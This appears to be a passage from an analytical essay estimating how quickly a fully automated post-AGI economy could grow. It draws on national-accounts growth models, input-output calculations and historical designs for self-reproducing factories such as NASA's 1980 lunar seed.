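Even with the caps, US output grows by 80 to 85% a year from about 2033, and the world economy grows about 200-fold over the 2030s. It doubles roughly every sixteen months, far faster than Metaculus forecasters expect after AGI. The LessWrong reviewer expects growth of 30 to 60% a year under looser restrictions than the plan proposes, but expects robots to spread faster than they do in *AI 2040*. *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, an otherwise admiring post, criticizes the group for not explaining its robot forecasts in more detail.

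Slowing AI down also shortens the lag, because factories have time to catch up. In this plan the US could have tens of millions of robots by 2032, about three years before AI matches the top human experts. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid work, though some of them may still work in factories and mines. The lag is longer if measured from AI that can do ordinary remote jobs, which would come earlier.

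## Growth models built from national accounts

In *AI 2040*, the world economy doubles about every sixteen months. National accounts can help check whether industry could grow that fast. Statistical agencies record the value of each industry's machines, buildings and power lines, and how much the industry produces with them in a year. Comparing the two gives a rough estimate of how long today's factories would take to build a second set of factories if there were enough workers.

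The answer is closer to a speed limit than a forecast, and it applies only once machines can do all the work.

### Dividing capital by output

Suppose a factory worth $1 billion needs no workers, makes $1 billion of factory equipment a year, and puts all of it into new factories. It could copy itself in a year, or in two years if it made half as much. Davidson and Hadshar apply this calculation to all US manufacturing, which in 2022 used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce about $2.6 trillion of value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services). Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a copying time of about two years.

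Davidson and Hadshar's note gives output and capital in billions of dollars when both should be in trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, an official series for manufacturing, gives $2.67 trillion for 2022. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces the government's capital accounts, gives $2.81 trillion of capital in nondurable manufacturing alone. The note also writes the formula as output divided by capital, which would give a growth rate of about 0.5 a year instead of a doubling time. The two-year result is still correct because Davidson and Hadshar's actual calculation divides capital by output.

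The original factories alone would take two years to produce output equal to their own value. If each new factory immediately started producing more factories, growth would compound and the doubling time would be 2 × ln 2, or about 1.4 years, before accounting for machines wearing out.

Davidson and Hadshar use a different method to reduce the doubling time from two years to about one. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and robots would cost money, though less than the wages they replaced. But factories without workers could run day and night, and superhuman management might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Much of the reduction therefore depends on how much better AI would run a factory, which can't be estimated from national accounts.

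The calculation also counts a dollar of any product as a dollar of machinery. But about half of the $5.4 trillion is in plants that make food, fuel, chemicals and other nondurable goods, and those plants can't make machinery. The calculation also omits the capital needed by the mines and power stations that supply the factories.

Their second method estimates how quickly a robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours as the average person, and twice as well, would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

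Davidson and Hadshar go on to explain why this is too fast. Today's robot makers can spread the cost of a plant over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, they would have to recover that cost about ten times as quickly, and building plants in a hurry would cost more. These corrections bring the estimate to between one and two years. AI could then replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price, which would bring the estimate back to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method. Another weakness is that a robot can earn $240,000 a year only while robots are scarce. Once robots do most manual work, their earnings will fall, and growth will depend on how fast industry can make steel and motors.

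In the main text, they estimate that the first doubling takes "on the order of a year", but at the end of the appendix, after allowing for real-world conditions, they estimate "a few years". The longer estimate is probably safer, because their own historical examples of fast growth (solar panels, smartphones and electric cars) doubled about every two years.

### Whether growth would speed up

With fixed technology, the robot stock would keep doubling at the same pace. Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to quicken because costs usually fall as an industry gains experience. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

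Davidson and Hadshar have no trustworthy data for robots, so they collect estimates from other industries of how many times production must double before costs halve. The estimates are about three doublings for the economy as a whole, two to ten for energy technologies, and only 0.2 for computer chips. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates one doubling for robots but doesn't provide its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of one to five.

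The assumed rate at which costs fall makes a large difference. Suppose the first doubling of the robot stock takes a year, and costs and doubling times both halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months, so the stock grows 512-fold in a little over five years. At a constant pace, that growth would take nine years. It would take about two years if costs halved after every doubling, and seven if they halved after every five.

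Davidson and Hadshar also extend the curves to the point where robots would run short of energy. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power a hundred trillion humanoids, about a billion times as many as have been built. The doubling time at that point would be a few days on their cautious assumption and less than a second on their most aggressive one. No factory could work that fast, so at least the steeper curves must stop holding before then. They note that a kind of capital that improves more slowly, such as buildings, could slow the growth of everything else.

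Growth theory gives another reason to expect acceleration. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that, in standard models, a bigger economy produces more inventions, which make all its workers and machines more productive. Unlike the human workforce, the number of AI workers can grow in step with the economy, so once AI replaces labour, every input grows together and each round of growth is faster than the last. Epoch AI also warns that today's growth rates may depend partly on bottlenecks missing from the models.

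The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that research productivity is falling sharply, meaning each improvement takes more research effort than the last. Defenders of the models answer that growth can still accelerate if this decline is slow enough. The dispute is more about later doublings than the first, because a fully automated economy could keep building copies of its existing factories even if invention stopped.

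### Following the supply chain

Binder avoids the cereal-plant problem by tracking what every industry buys. An input-output table, one part of the national accounts, shows, for example, how much steel goes into cars and how much electricity goes into steel. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* combines a 398-industry table for the United States with data on each industry's capital and how fast it wears out. It adds public roads, water systems and power utilities, which factories depend on but don't own.

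Every industry's output has to cover the materials that all the industries use up, the replacement of worn-out capital, and new capital. If nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the output of each industry, *A* gives the materials needed per dollar of output, *D* the replacements, *B* the capital, and *g* is the growth rate. With a single industry this becomes *g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) ÷ *b*. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of wear, and needs 75 cents of capital. The surplus is 45 cents, so growth is 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 0.6 a year, and output doubles in about fourteen months. With many industries, the calculation finds the highest rate at which all of them can grow together, and the mix of industries that allows it. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate,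 after the mathematician John von Neumann.

Binder then makes the model more realistic one step at a time. The table below shows doubling times in years, calculated from his growth rates. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Added to the model | Plants run as they do now | Round-the-clock shifts | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
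| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction lags | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

He expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots can change tools faster than people can but equipment still has to cool.

The cost of robots hardly affects growth. Binder assumes a $30,000 body that does the work of about four people, which is cheap compared with the machinery it operates. Even if robots and computers both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in about two years with plants running as they do now. The amount of computing needed to match a human brain is much less certain. Binder relies on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, whose plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand. In a reply to readers, Binder concedes that growth could be seriously slowed if AI needs a thousand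 times more computing than a brain, but he doesn't expect this to last because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

Raw materials slow growth less than one might expect. Copper ore has fallen from roughly 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today, and a much larger economy would have to mine even poorer ore, but aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the known reserves. With round-the-clock shifts, running everything on solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about eleven months to eighteen. Even that estimate is optimistic because it allows for only four hours of storage, which Binder agreed is not enough after a reader raised the issue.

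Similar calculations for other rich countries give doubling times of roughly one to two years, apart from Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are unreliable. Binder had no good data for China but guesses that it could grow somewhat faster, because its industry uses more labour and less machinery.

The sharpest objection to *The AI Industrial Explosion* came from a reader on LessWrong, who argued that doubling production of the most advanced computer chips every year could be the main bottleneck. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the capital a growing economy needs, and that building more plants can make up for long lead times. The reader still doubted that money could expand such a complicated industry so quickly, and thought the limit might appear only after several doublings. Binder admitted that he hadn't looked into the question in detail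 and that a chip bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector of his data.

The reader has a point, because an input-output table records what chips cost, not how hard it is to make more of them. It counts a dollar spent on sheet metal the same as a dollar spent on lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips and which very few firms can make. Another reader suggested that plants could quickly increase production of older, simpler chips. That would help if those chips could run the AI that controls robots.

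### Getting from today's economy to the fast one

An economy can double every year only if it has the right mix of industries, and no country has that mix. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery accounts for 17% of output, compared with about 1% in the United States today, and primary metals account for nearly 7%, compared with 0.6%. The second part of his series estimates how long the change would take.

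He begins with a simple model in which investors build a fully automated sector alongside the old economy. Let *K* be the new sector's capital and *Y* the old economy's yearly output, which stays constant. The new sector reinvests everything and grows at rate *g*. Each year the old economy also puts a share *s* of its output into it:

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

If the new sector starts from nothing, the solution is

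*K*(*t*) = (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector alone produces *Y*. If each dollar of yearly output takes *k* dollars of capital, this happens when *K* = *kY*. Putting that into the solution and rearranging gives the time to the first doubling:

*T* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

This example uses the round numbers *g* = 0.6 and *k* = 3. The United States invests about 13% of its GDP in buildings, equipment and housing. If all of that went to the new sector, *T* would be ln(14.8) ÷ 0.6, or 4.5 years. If only 0.1% of GDP went there, *T* would be ln(1,801) ÷ 0.6, or 12.5 years. Binder puts the two cases at about five and twelve years. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only about eight years, because most of the new sector's investment soon comes from its own output. When *s* is small, halving it delays the first doubling by about one doubling time,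 which is fourteen months here.

Thirteen per cent is too high, since some of that money replaces worn-out machines and roofs that the old economy needs to keep its output constant. With *s* at 5%, full automation takes about six years. The growth rate, *g*, matters much more. Halving it from 0.6 to 0.3 would make the 13% case take almost seven years.

This model assumes that money can buy whatever the new sector needs. Real investors can't buy more machine tools than the machine-tool industry can make, so Binder also models 71 industries separately. In this version, an imaginary planner decides each year how much every industry produces and invests. Household consumption and foreign trade stay at today's levels, and all remaining output goes into growth.

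Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Energy output grows the slowest, because energy is already a large part of the economy, which leaves fewer resources to redirect to it, and because power stations need a lot of capital. The table shows how many years energy output takes to grow when robots and computers have to be paid for.

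| Energy output | Plants run as they do now | Round-the-clock use |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Making labour free shortens the first doubling at present rates of use only slightly, to 4.1 years. Energy output does not double within two years in any of Binder's cases, even when the planner reinvests everything it can. Later doublings are faster because by then the economy has more of the industries it needs.

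In these figures, a power station starts working as soon as somebody pays for it. Binder corrects for this by adding a construction lag. The fastest large factory projects take about six months and most take one to two years, but he thinks robot crews working day and night could cut the average lag for all capital to between 0.3 and 0.5 years. People would also want to consume some of the new wealth. The next table shows the first doubling of energy output with both effects included, still assuming round-the-clock use.

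| Share of GDP saved | No construction lag | Half a year | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Binder's headline range for the first doubling is four to five years, and he doubts it would take much more than seven. But every figure in this table is based on plants running day and night. With present working hours, the first doubling takes more than four years even without a construction lag. Binder calls a 30% savings rate conservative, though private investment in the United States is about 18% of GDP. If people saved only 20%, energy output would take almost six years to double without a construction lag, and longer with one. A rich country that kept saving at its current rate could easily take more than seven years.

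Saving more than about 70% of GDP makes no difference, because at that point the machinery, metal and construction industries are already at full capacity. Extra savings can't buy more machines until those industries expand, which takes time regardless of how much money is available.

Tearing down old capital doesn't help much either. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, and Binder lets a planner strip shops and offices for steel, wiring and machinery. He finds that this saves a few months at most, even if the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of the parts. Most of that capital is producing things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which contains little that a steelworks can use. This doesn't rule out converting car plants to make robots, but such plants are a small part of the total.

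### Cheaper machines and faster power

So far Binder has kept today's production methods and changed only who does the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026) also lets firms choose the methods that suit an economy with cheap labour and estimates that such an economy could double every four to eight months.

The best-supported saving comes from removing what factories need only because people work in them, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. With short construction lags, this raises the maximum growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Better management and cheaper, shorter-lived machines would raise it further. A machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because by the time it wears out it will be a negligible part of the capital stock. Binder is less sure how far engineers could go in making machines cheaper and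 shorter-lived.

He also looks at American input-output tables going back to 1947, and finds that the economy of that year could have grown more than twice as fast as today's if labour had been free. Since then, industry has mostly advanced by replacing workers with machinery. A steel mill that once employed fifty people may now employ five, but it uses much more capital per ton of steel. If robots were cheap, the older, labour-intensive method would often be better.

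This finding is a problem for the experience-curve argument. Costs in many industries fell partly because firms saved labour, and saving labour won't help factories reproduce faster once labour is almost free. If future progress resembled the past seventy years, robot-made goods could get cheaper in dollars without the economy growing any faster. AI engineers would presumably aim for machines that need less capital, but the historical curves don't show how quickly they would succeed.

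Construction lags also reduce growth by a larger share when growth is faster. If capital would grow at rate *r* with no lag, but new plants take *τ* years to start working, its growth rate *g* satisfies *g*e^(*gτ*) = *r*. With a six-month lag, a rate of 0.6 per year falls to 0.47, a loss of about a fifth, while a rate of 2 falls to 1.13, a loss of more than two-fifths. Past a certain point, better machines add little to growth unless construction also gets faster.

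Energy is the other obstacle. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), Binder calculates how long each industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself. A power system built from today's solar panels takes about 1.6 years, far longer than steel or machine tools, mostly because the panels are built to survive decades of weather. He designs a much flimsier system with thin panels and minimal wiring, meant to last one year. It would generate the energy used to build it in roughly ten days, even with power lines a thousand kilometres long. When he includes the panel factories and the time it takes to build them, the shortest doubling time is between ten days and a month.

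That limit applies only to the energy industry, and it allows for decades of engineering progress, including a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder finds that even if energy were free, the maximum growth rate with otherwise current technology would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He thinks robots and chips could be harder to speed up than solar panels, since they depend on longer supply chains. Nobody has done a similar calculation for a lithography machine, and the result would probably be much less encouraging.

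These are also maximum rates for an economy that already has the right industries. They matter less for the first few years, when foundries and machine shops are in short supply.

### Testing the premises

Binder's timeline starts at full automation, so the time it takes to develop capable robots has to be added. If that took three years, energy output would first double seven or eight years after human-level AI, or sooner if investors started building early. Binder allows that investors might be slow to redirect their money at first, which would add time. But he expects the economy to have shifted towards automation before AGI arrives, which would shorten the transition.

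Doubling energy output is also different from automating the factories. In the round-the-clock case, there are more than 20 million robots by around the fourth year. Binder estimates that each does the work of about four people, so they could replace 80 million workers, several times the number employed in US manufacturing. On this model, industry could stop needing human labour around the time energy output first doubles, or earlier. The robots would still have to be in the right places and able to do the last few jobs, but a model of whole industries can't show whether they would be.

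The least realistic part is the planner, who knows in the first month how many transformers the country will need in the third year and makes every industry expand in the right order. Real firms have to guess. A steelmaker that doubts the robot boom will last has good reason not to build a mill, and if enough steelmakers hold back, the boom slows. Capable AI might forecast demand better than today's managers, and a government could place orders years ahead, as governments do in wartime. Even so, the planner's results are the fastest possible with the assumed technology, and a real economy would take longer.

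Accounting for trade has the opposite effect. The United States could import machine tools, transformers and metals instead of waiting for its own industries to grow, which would shorten the early years when those goods are scarcest. China already has a larger heavy industry and would start closer to the right mix. But importing works only while other countries are willing to sell. If every large country tried to grow at once, each would want to keep its own machine tools, and the world as a whole can't import anything. Binder's national model is therefore more useful for describing large countries all trying to grow at once than one country growing while the others carry on as normal.

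Another LessWrong reader asked who would buy all this output, since people have no use for a new car every other day. A second reader replied that states could spend almost unlimited amounts on an arms race. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview from July 2026, Binder also argues that competition makes restraint unstable. If two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will be about twice as large after two years. He argues that the economy could come close to doubling every year even under heavy regulation.

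That argument explains why a government might want fast growth, but it doesn't show that one would choose it. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder thinks economists who predict a few extra points of growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. He is right that the physical capacity for faster growth exists. But economists could expect full automation and still predict slow growth if they thought voters would rather spend the proceeds than save half of them, or would refuse to live beside a new smelter.

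## Engineering designs for self-reproducing factories

Since the 1940s, mathematicians and engineers have studied whether one set of machines could make every part of a second set. National accounts can't show this because they record only what machinery costs. Many of the detailed designs are for the Moon, where human workers would be most expensive. These designs usually begin with a seed factory, the smallest set of machines from which a self-reproducing industry could grow.

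The growth times in these designs start when a working seed begins to operate. They leave out the time needed to develop the seed, and nobody has yet developed one.

### Von Neumann's four parts

John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. His machine has four parts: a constructor that builds whatever its instructions describe, a copier that duplicates instructions, a controller that runs the constructor and copier in the right order, and a set of instructions that describes the other three parts.

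To reproduce the machine, the constructor follows the instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the instructions, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases that machine.

Sceptics had argued that a machine could not reproduce itself, because a complete description of the machine would have to contain a description of itself, and so on for ever. Von Neumann avoided this problem by using the instructions in two ways. The constructor follows them to build the new machine, and the copier duplicates them without interpreting them, so they don't have to describe themselves. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, note that biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways. If the instructions also describe another product, the machine makes that product as well as its own copy,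 as a useful factory would have to.

Von Neumann also argued that machines below some minimum complexity can only make machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make equally or more complex ones. He didn't say where that minimum lies for a real factory.

Von Neumann's machine also doesn't have to mine ore or manufacture its own parts. It sits in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of finished part float in unlimited numbers. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes them as switches, delays, girders, sensors, and devices that grip, cut and weld. If the supplied parts are complete enough, reproduction becomes trivial, as when a robot only has to insert a fuse into another robot. Von Neumann showed that self-reproduction involves no logical contradiction, but he did not show how a machine could manufacture the parts it needs.

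### NASA's lunar factory

In 1979 Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, said in a speech that the technology for a self-replicating machine was already available and that development might take "a decade or so". A NASA working group had calculated that 100 tons of ordinary equipment on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while equipment that could also reproduce itself would take less than 20 years.

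NASA brought 65 scientists, engineers and staff to Santa Clara the following summer to study automation in space. According to Freitas and Merkle, the organisers wanted to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication, but Frosch insisted on it, and four participants, including Robert Freitas, formed their own team. Their design appears in Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*.

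The seed weighs about 100 tons and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. It grows outwards as robots add machinery around the edge.

| Part of the seed | Job | Mass in tons |
|---|---|---|
| Paving robots | Melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Separate soil into useful elements | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | Cast parts and finish them with lasers | 0.1–20.4 |
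| Assembly and storage | Fit parts together, store and move them | 2.1–3.2 |
| Mobile robots | Install and repair machines | 4 |
| Computer and navigation | Run the factory, guide the robots | 3.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supply power | 22 |
| **Total** | | **63.1–145.6** |

The two best-known figures, 100 tons and one year to replicate, were both assumptions. The team chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have carried about that much to the Moon, and because Frosch had already used the figure in public. They picked one year as a trial value, then estimated how much equipment could make 100 tons of its own components in that time. The estimate fit the 100-ton assumption, which they took as tentative evidence that the design was feasible. But the range of estimates is wide. The same chapter describes a second self-replicating factory that might need gigawatts of power, roughly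 a thousand times the 1.7 megawatts needed by the 100-ton seed, though the second factory may also be much larger.

The team wrote that output could reach about a million tons a year after ten years, and more than four billion tons a year after eighteen, roughly as much as all human industry produced at the time. These are working years, each of which takes two calendar years in the accompanying table, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the long lunar night. The figures also come from the faster of two growth assumptions.

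| Time since landing | Each factory copies itself | All factories cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 working years (20 calendar) | 51,200 tons a year | 1.24 million tons a year |
| 18 working years (36 calendar) | 13.1 million tons a year | 3.69 billion tons a year |

So even the faster assumption doesn't reach four billion tons. It also contains what looks like an arithmetical slip. In this version, all the existing factories work together on one new factory at a time, and the time to reach *N* factories is

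*T* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*

In the table, setting up the seed takes the first year and building the second factory takes another half a year, although a lone factory needs a whole year to copy itself. Correcting this delays everything by one working year. Output would then be about 455,000 tons a year after ten working years, a little over a third of the table's figure, and about 1.4 billion tons a year after eighteen.

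The slower version doubles every two calendar years, similar to Davidson and Hadshar's initial estimate from American factory accounts. The similarity means little, because the lunar figure follows directly from the assumed replication time.

The team proposed developing the factory in four phases, each with less outside help. In Phase A, a robot arm would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts and load its program into the copy, which would then have to build another. In Phase B, the arm would assemble other products too. Phase C would replace the finished parts with metal bars, ingots and sheets, so the system would need machines for making parts, including the parts of those machines. In Phase D, the hardest, the system would start from ordinary rock and soil.

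The team's *Conclusions and Recommendations* urged NASA to start on a laboratory demonstration at once and to have a factory working on the Moon early in the twenty-first century. That schedule implies at least twenty years of development for a factory that would copy itself in two calendar years. NASA's new leadership chose not to fund the plan.

The factory would probably have failed anyway because of its software. The team estimated that describing the seed and its site would take about 272 gigabits (34 gigabytes), which now fits on a cheap memory card, but nobody knew how to write a program that could run a mine, a chemical works and a machine shop without help. In *Realization*, their section on how to proceed, the team expected the software to be very complex and acknowledged that the technology was not mature. They also considered having people operate the factory remotely from Earth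 or live in it as a crew.

### Four kinds of closure

A factory's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that it can supply itself. A factory with full closure can still take in sunlight and soil, as long as it processes them itself.

A factory has parts closure if it can make every component of every machine it contains. Adding a machine to make a missing part may introduce new parts that the factory must also be able to make. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making them requires machines with 500 new kinds, which in turn require 250 more. If the pattern continues, the total will reach about 2,000. If each kind of part required 0.9 new kinds on average, the total would be about 10,000, and if each required one or more, it would grow without limit.

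The list does end, because existing machines, with human help, make every machine in the world economy. But Freitas and Zachary (1981), in their paper on the same lunar factory, wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

Materials closure depends on what the machines contain and what is in the ground. The NASA team measured it by the amount of soil the factory must process for each kilogram of machinery. For any one element, this is

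*R* = *O* ÷ (*E* × *I*)

where *O* is the element's share of the finished machine, *I* its share of the soil, and *E* the fraction that the factory manages to extract. Lunar soil is about 13% iron, so a machine that is 60% iron needs only five kilograms of soil per kilogram for its iron, if the factory extracts 93% of it. The same soil has about 14 parts per million of copper. A machine that is just 1% copper therefore needs about 750 kilograms.

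Most of the soil a self-reproducing factory must process goes to supplying the last few per cent of its materials. For three mixes of materials, the team found that between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil would supply at least 90% of what a kilogram of machinery needs. Supplying everything would take 45 kilograms for a lunar factory limited to 18 elements, and almost 3,000 for one that used the 84 elements in American industry. Designers can therefore make closure much easier by avoiding rare elements, provided that the substitutes work.

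Energy closure looks easier. Running at 1.7 megawatts for a working year, the seed would have about 150 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of new machinery, roughly ten times what a smelter uses to make a kilogram of aluminium. Information closure means the factory can control every step by itself. A factory that makes all its own parts still lacks information closure if people on Earth have to drive its robots.

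The factory also has to make enough of each part, and make it fast enough. If each copy needs 10,000 bearings and the factory's only bearing machine makes 5,000 a year, copying takes at least two years, however quickly the factory makes everything else.

### What the missing five per cent costs

Studies in the late 1970s found that some lunar production systems could reach 90 to 96% closure, the share of its own parts that a system can make. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

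A 100-ton factory that could make 95% of its own mass would need to import only five tons for each copy. But if the number of factories doubles every year, so do the imports.

| Year | Factories at year's end | Imports that year, 95% closure | Imports that year, 99% closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 tons | 1 ton |
| 5 | 32 | 80 tons | 16 tons |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,560 tons | 512 tons |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2.6 million tons | 520,000 tons |

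The table omits spare parts for factories that are already running. Raising closure from 95% to 99% cuts the need for vitamin parts by four-fifths, but at this rate of growth, demand returns to its earlier level in a little over two years. If the outside supplier can't expand, exponential growth stops. For example, a supplier that can deliver 1,000 tons of vitamin parts a year limits the system to 200 new factories a year, even if the system already has a million factories.

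Chips are the hardest gap to close because they weigh almost nothing but take an enormous amount of equipment to make. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, point out that chip-making machinery would be costly to launch and would take up much of a young industry's capacity to reproduce. A factory that imports its chips can therefore have very high closure by mass without doing one of the hardest manufacturing jobs. The NASA table lists three tons of equipment for making electronics, but the low-end total apparently omits it, since the whole fabrication sector weighs only 137 kilograms in that case.

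Bearings and measuring instruments raise a related problem. A machine tool can't cut more accurately than its moving parts allow, so a factory that makes poor bearings will make poor machine tools, which will then make more poor bearings.

### Later designs

The designs differ far more in replication time than in how ambitious their goals are. The table compares them and includes two growth times, calculated by assuming that the number of machines doubles in each replication period.

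| Design | Starting mass | Time to copy itself | Time to large scale | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's interstellar probe, 1980 | 443 tons | 53.7 years | About 540 years to grow a thousandfold (calculated) | None nearby, since it works at other stars |
| NASA lunar factory, 1980 | 100 tons | 1 working year, or 2 calendar years | 22 calendar years to reach 1,024 factories | None in the main version |
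| Lackner and Wendt's desert machines, 1995 | About 20 kg | About 4.6 months | Just under 4 years to grow a thousandfold (calculated) | Little, since the inputs are sunlight, dirt and air |
| Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry | 7.7 tons at first, 12–41 tons in all | About 2 years per generation | About 20 years to reach 156–40,000 tons | Remote operators at first, then supervisors |

The masses and replication times in the first three rows come from Freitas and Merkle. The NASA study gives the mass of the probe's seed as 433 tons rather than their 443, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.

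Freitas and Merkle plot replication time against mass for these designs and suggest that it rises with the fourth root of mass, so a machine sixteen times as heavy takes twice as long to copy itself. These examples fit the rule only loosely. The probe should take about one and a half times as long as the lunar factory, but it takes 54 times as long. The replication times are also design figures rather than measurements, and a time of one year was simply assumed.

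Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt's figure of 20 kilograms should also be read carefully, because no single machine in their design reproduces alone. They proposed a colony of specialised robots called auxons. Freitas and Merkle describe the auxons as working together to enlarge a field of solar panels and build more robots. In Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself*, a magazine account of the idea, the robots are the size of suitcases and run along ceramic tracks, and one type only scrapes up dirt. The smallest colony that could reproduce would therefore weigh more than one auxon.

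Metzger and colleagues, all at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, try to avoid launching a complete factory. Their first shipment has excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. This equipment can't copy itself, but it makes cruder machines that then make better ones. The cruder machines are two and a half times as heavy because the local alloys are poor. People on Earth operate the robots at first, despite a radio delay of about two and a half seconds. Local electronics gradually replace imported ones, making up 90% of the total in the third generation and all of it in the sixth.

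The lunar industry that Metzger and colleagues propose builds its first chip-making machines with chips from Earth. It needs only one laboratory to supply chips to every site on the Moon because they, like Forethought, expect a network of specialised plants to reproduce as a whole.

Small changes in the assumptions compound over six generations. In the faster version, NASA launches 41 tons in total and ends up with 40,000 tons of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. In the slower version, the machines work at half the rate, and NASA ends up with 60 robots and 156 tons of equipment, about 250 times less. Cutting usable sunlight from 70% to 40% of the lunar month reduces growth more than tenfold.

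The plan also optimistically assumes that each printer makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour, when commercial printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At those speeds a generation could take ten years instead of two, which might extend the whole programme to about sixty years. Metzger and colleagues suggest casting most parts in moulds, which should be fast enough. Their estimate of launch mass also doesn't include the cost of developing the machines and paying the remote operators.

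### What people have built

Working replicators are much simpler, and all depend on ready-made parts. In the late 1950s, several researchers built small mechanical models that could reproduce in carefully prepared surroundings. Lionel Penrose made shaped blocks that hooked together into copies of a starting pair when he shook them in a tray. His setup resembles von Neumann's reservoir of floating parts, but it has no general-purpose constructor.

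RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, produced a 3D printer that can print many of its own plastic parts. A person still has to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods, and assemble the printer.

The American company Zyvex planned something closer to Phase A, with tiny robot arms that would assemble more arms in exponentially growing numbers. According to Freitas and Merkle, Zyvex received a five-year, $25 million government contract in 2001 to develop very small assemblers, and a patent on the replicating system in 2003. Even if the system had worked, it would have had no materials closure, because the arms would have assembled parts made by a conventional chip-style process.

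### What better software would change

The fully automatic designs all relied on control software that did not exist. Human-level AI should supply most of it, since planning production, diagnosing faults and directing robots can largely be done remotely. It could also help with closure. Engineers have to add a machine to the design for each missing part, then look for the new gaps that these machines create. The NASA team found its own procedure for this cumbersome. A large number of AI engineers working together could do it faster. The factory would still need equipment to make bearings and chips, however well the AI understood them.

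The problem is less severe on Earth at first. Industry already makes all its own machines and materials, with people doing some of the work, so robot makers can buy chips and bearings instead of building a small copy of the whole supply chain. Parts would run short only when robot production outgrew its suppliers. Cotra's test, whether industry could survive without people, is harder to meet because machines would have to take over the remaining human jobs at all those suppliers, including the firms that make chip-making equipment.

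A sound design can also exist on paper long before anyone builds it. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could propel a rocket fast enough for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful examples, and including failed designs would make the record look worse. AI might shorten such a delay considerably, but engineers would still have to build and run each phase of a seed factory to find out what breaks.

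Even if AI cut NASA's twenty years of development to two, the seed would need another ten years to grow from 100 tons to about 100,000, assuming it ran on Earth without stopping at night and copied itself every year. It would then be producing about 100,000 tons of machinery a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant already produces fifteen times that weight in cars, so a country could save a lot of time by starting with the factories it already has.

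## Converting car and electronics plants: the historical record

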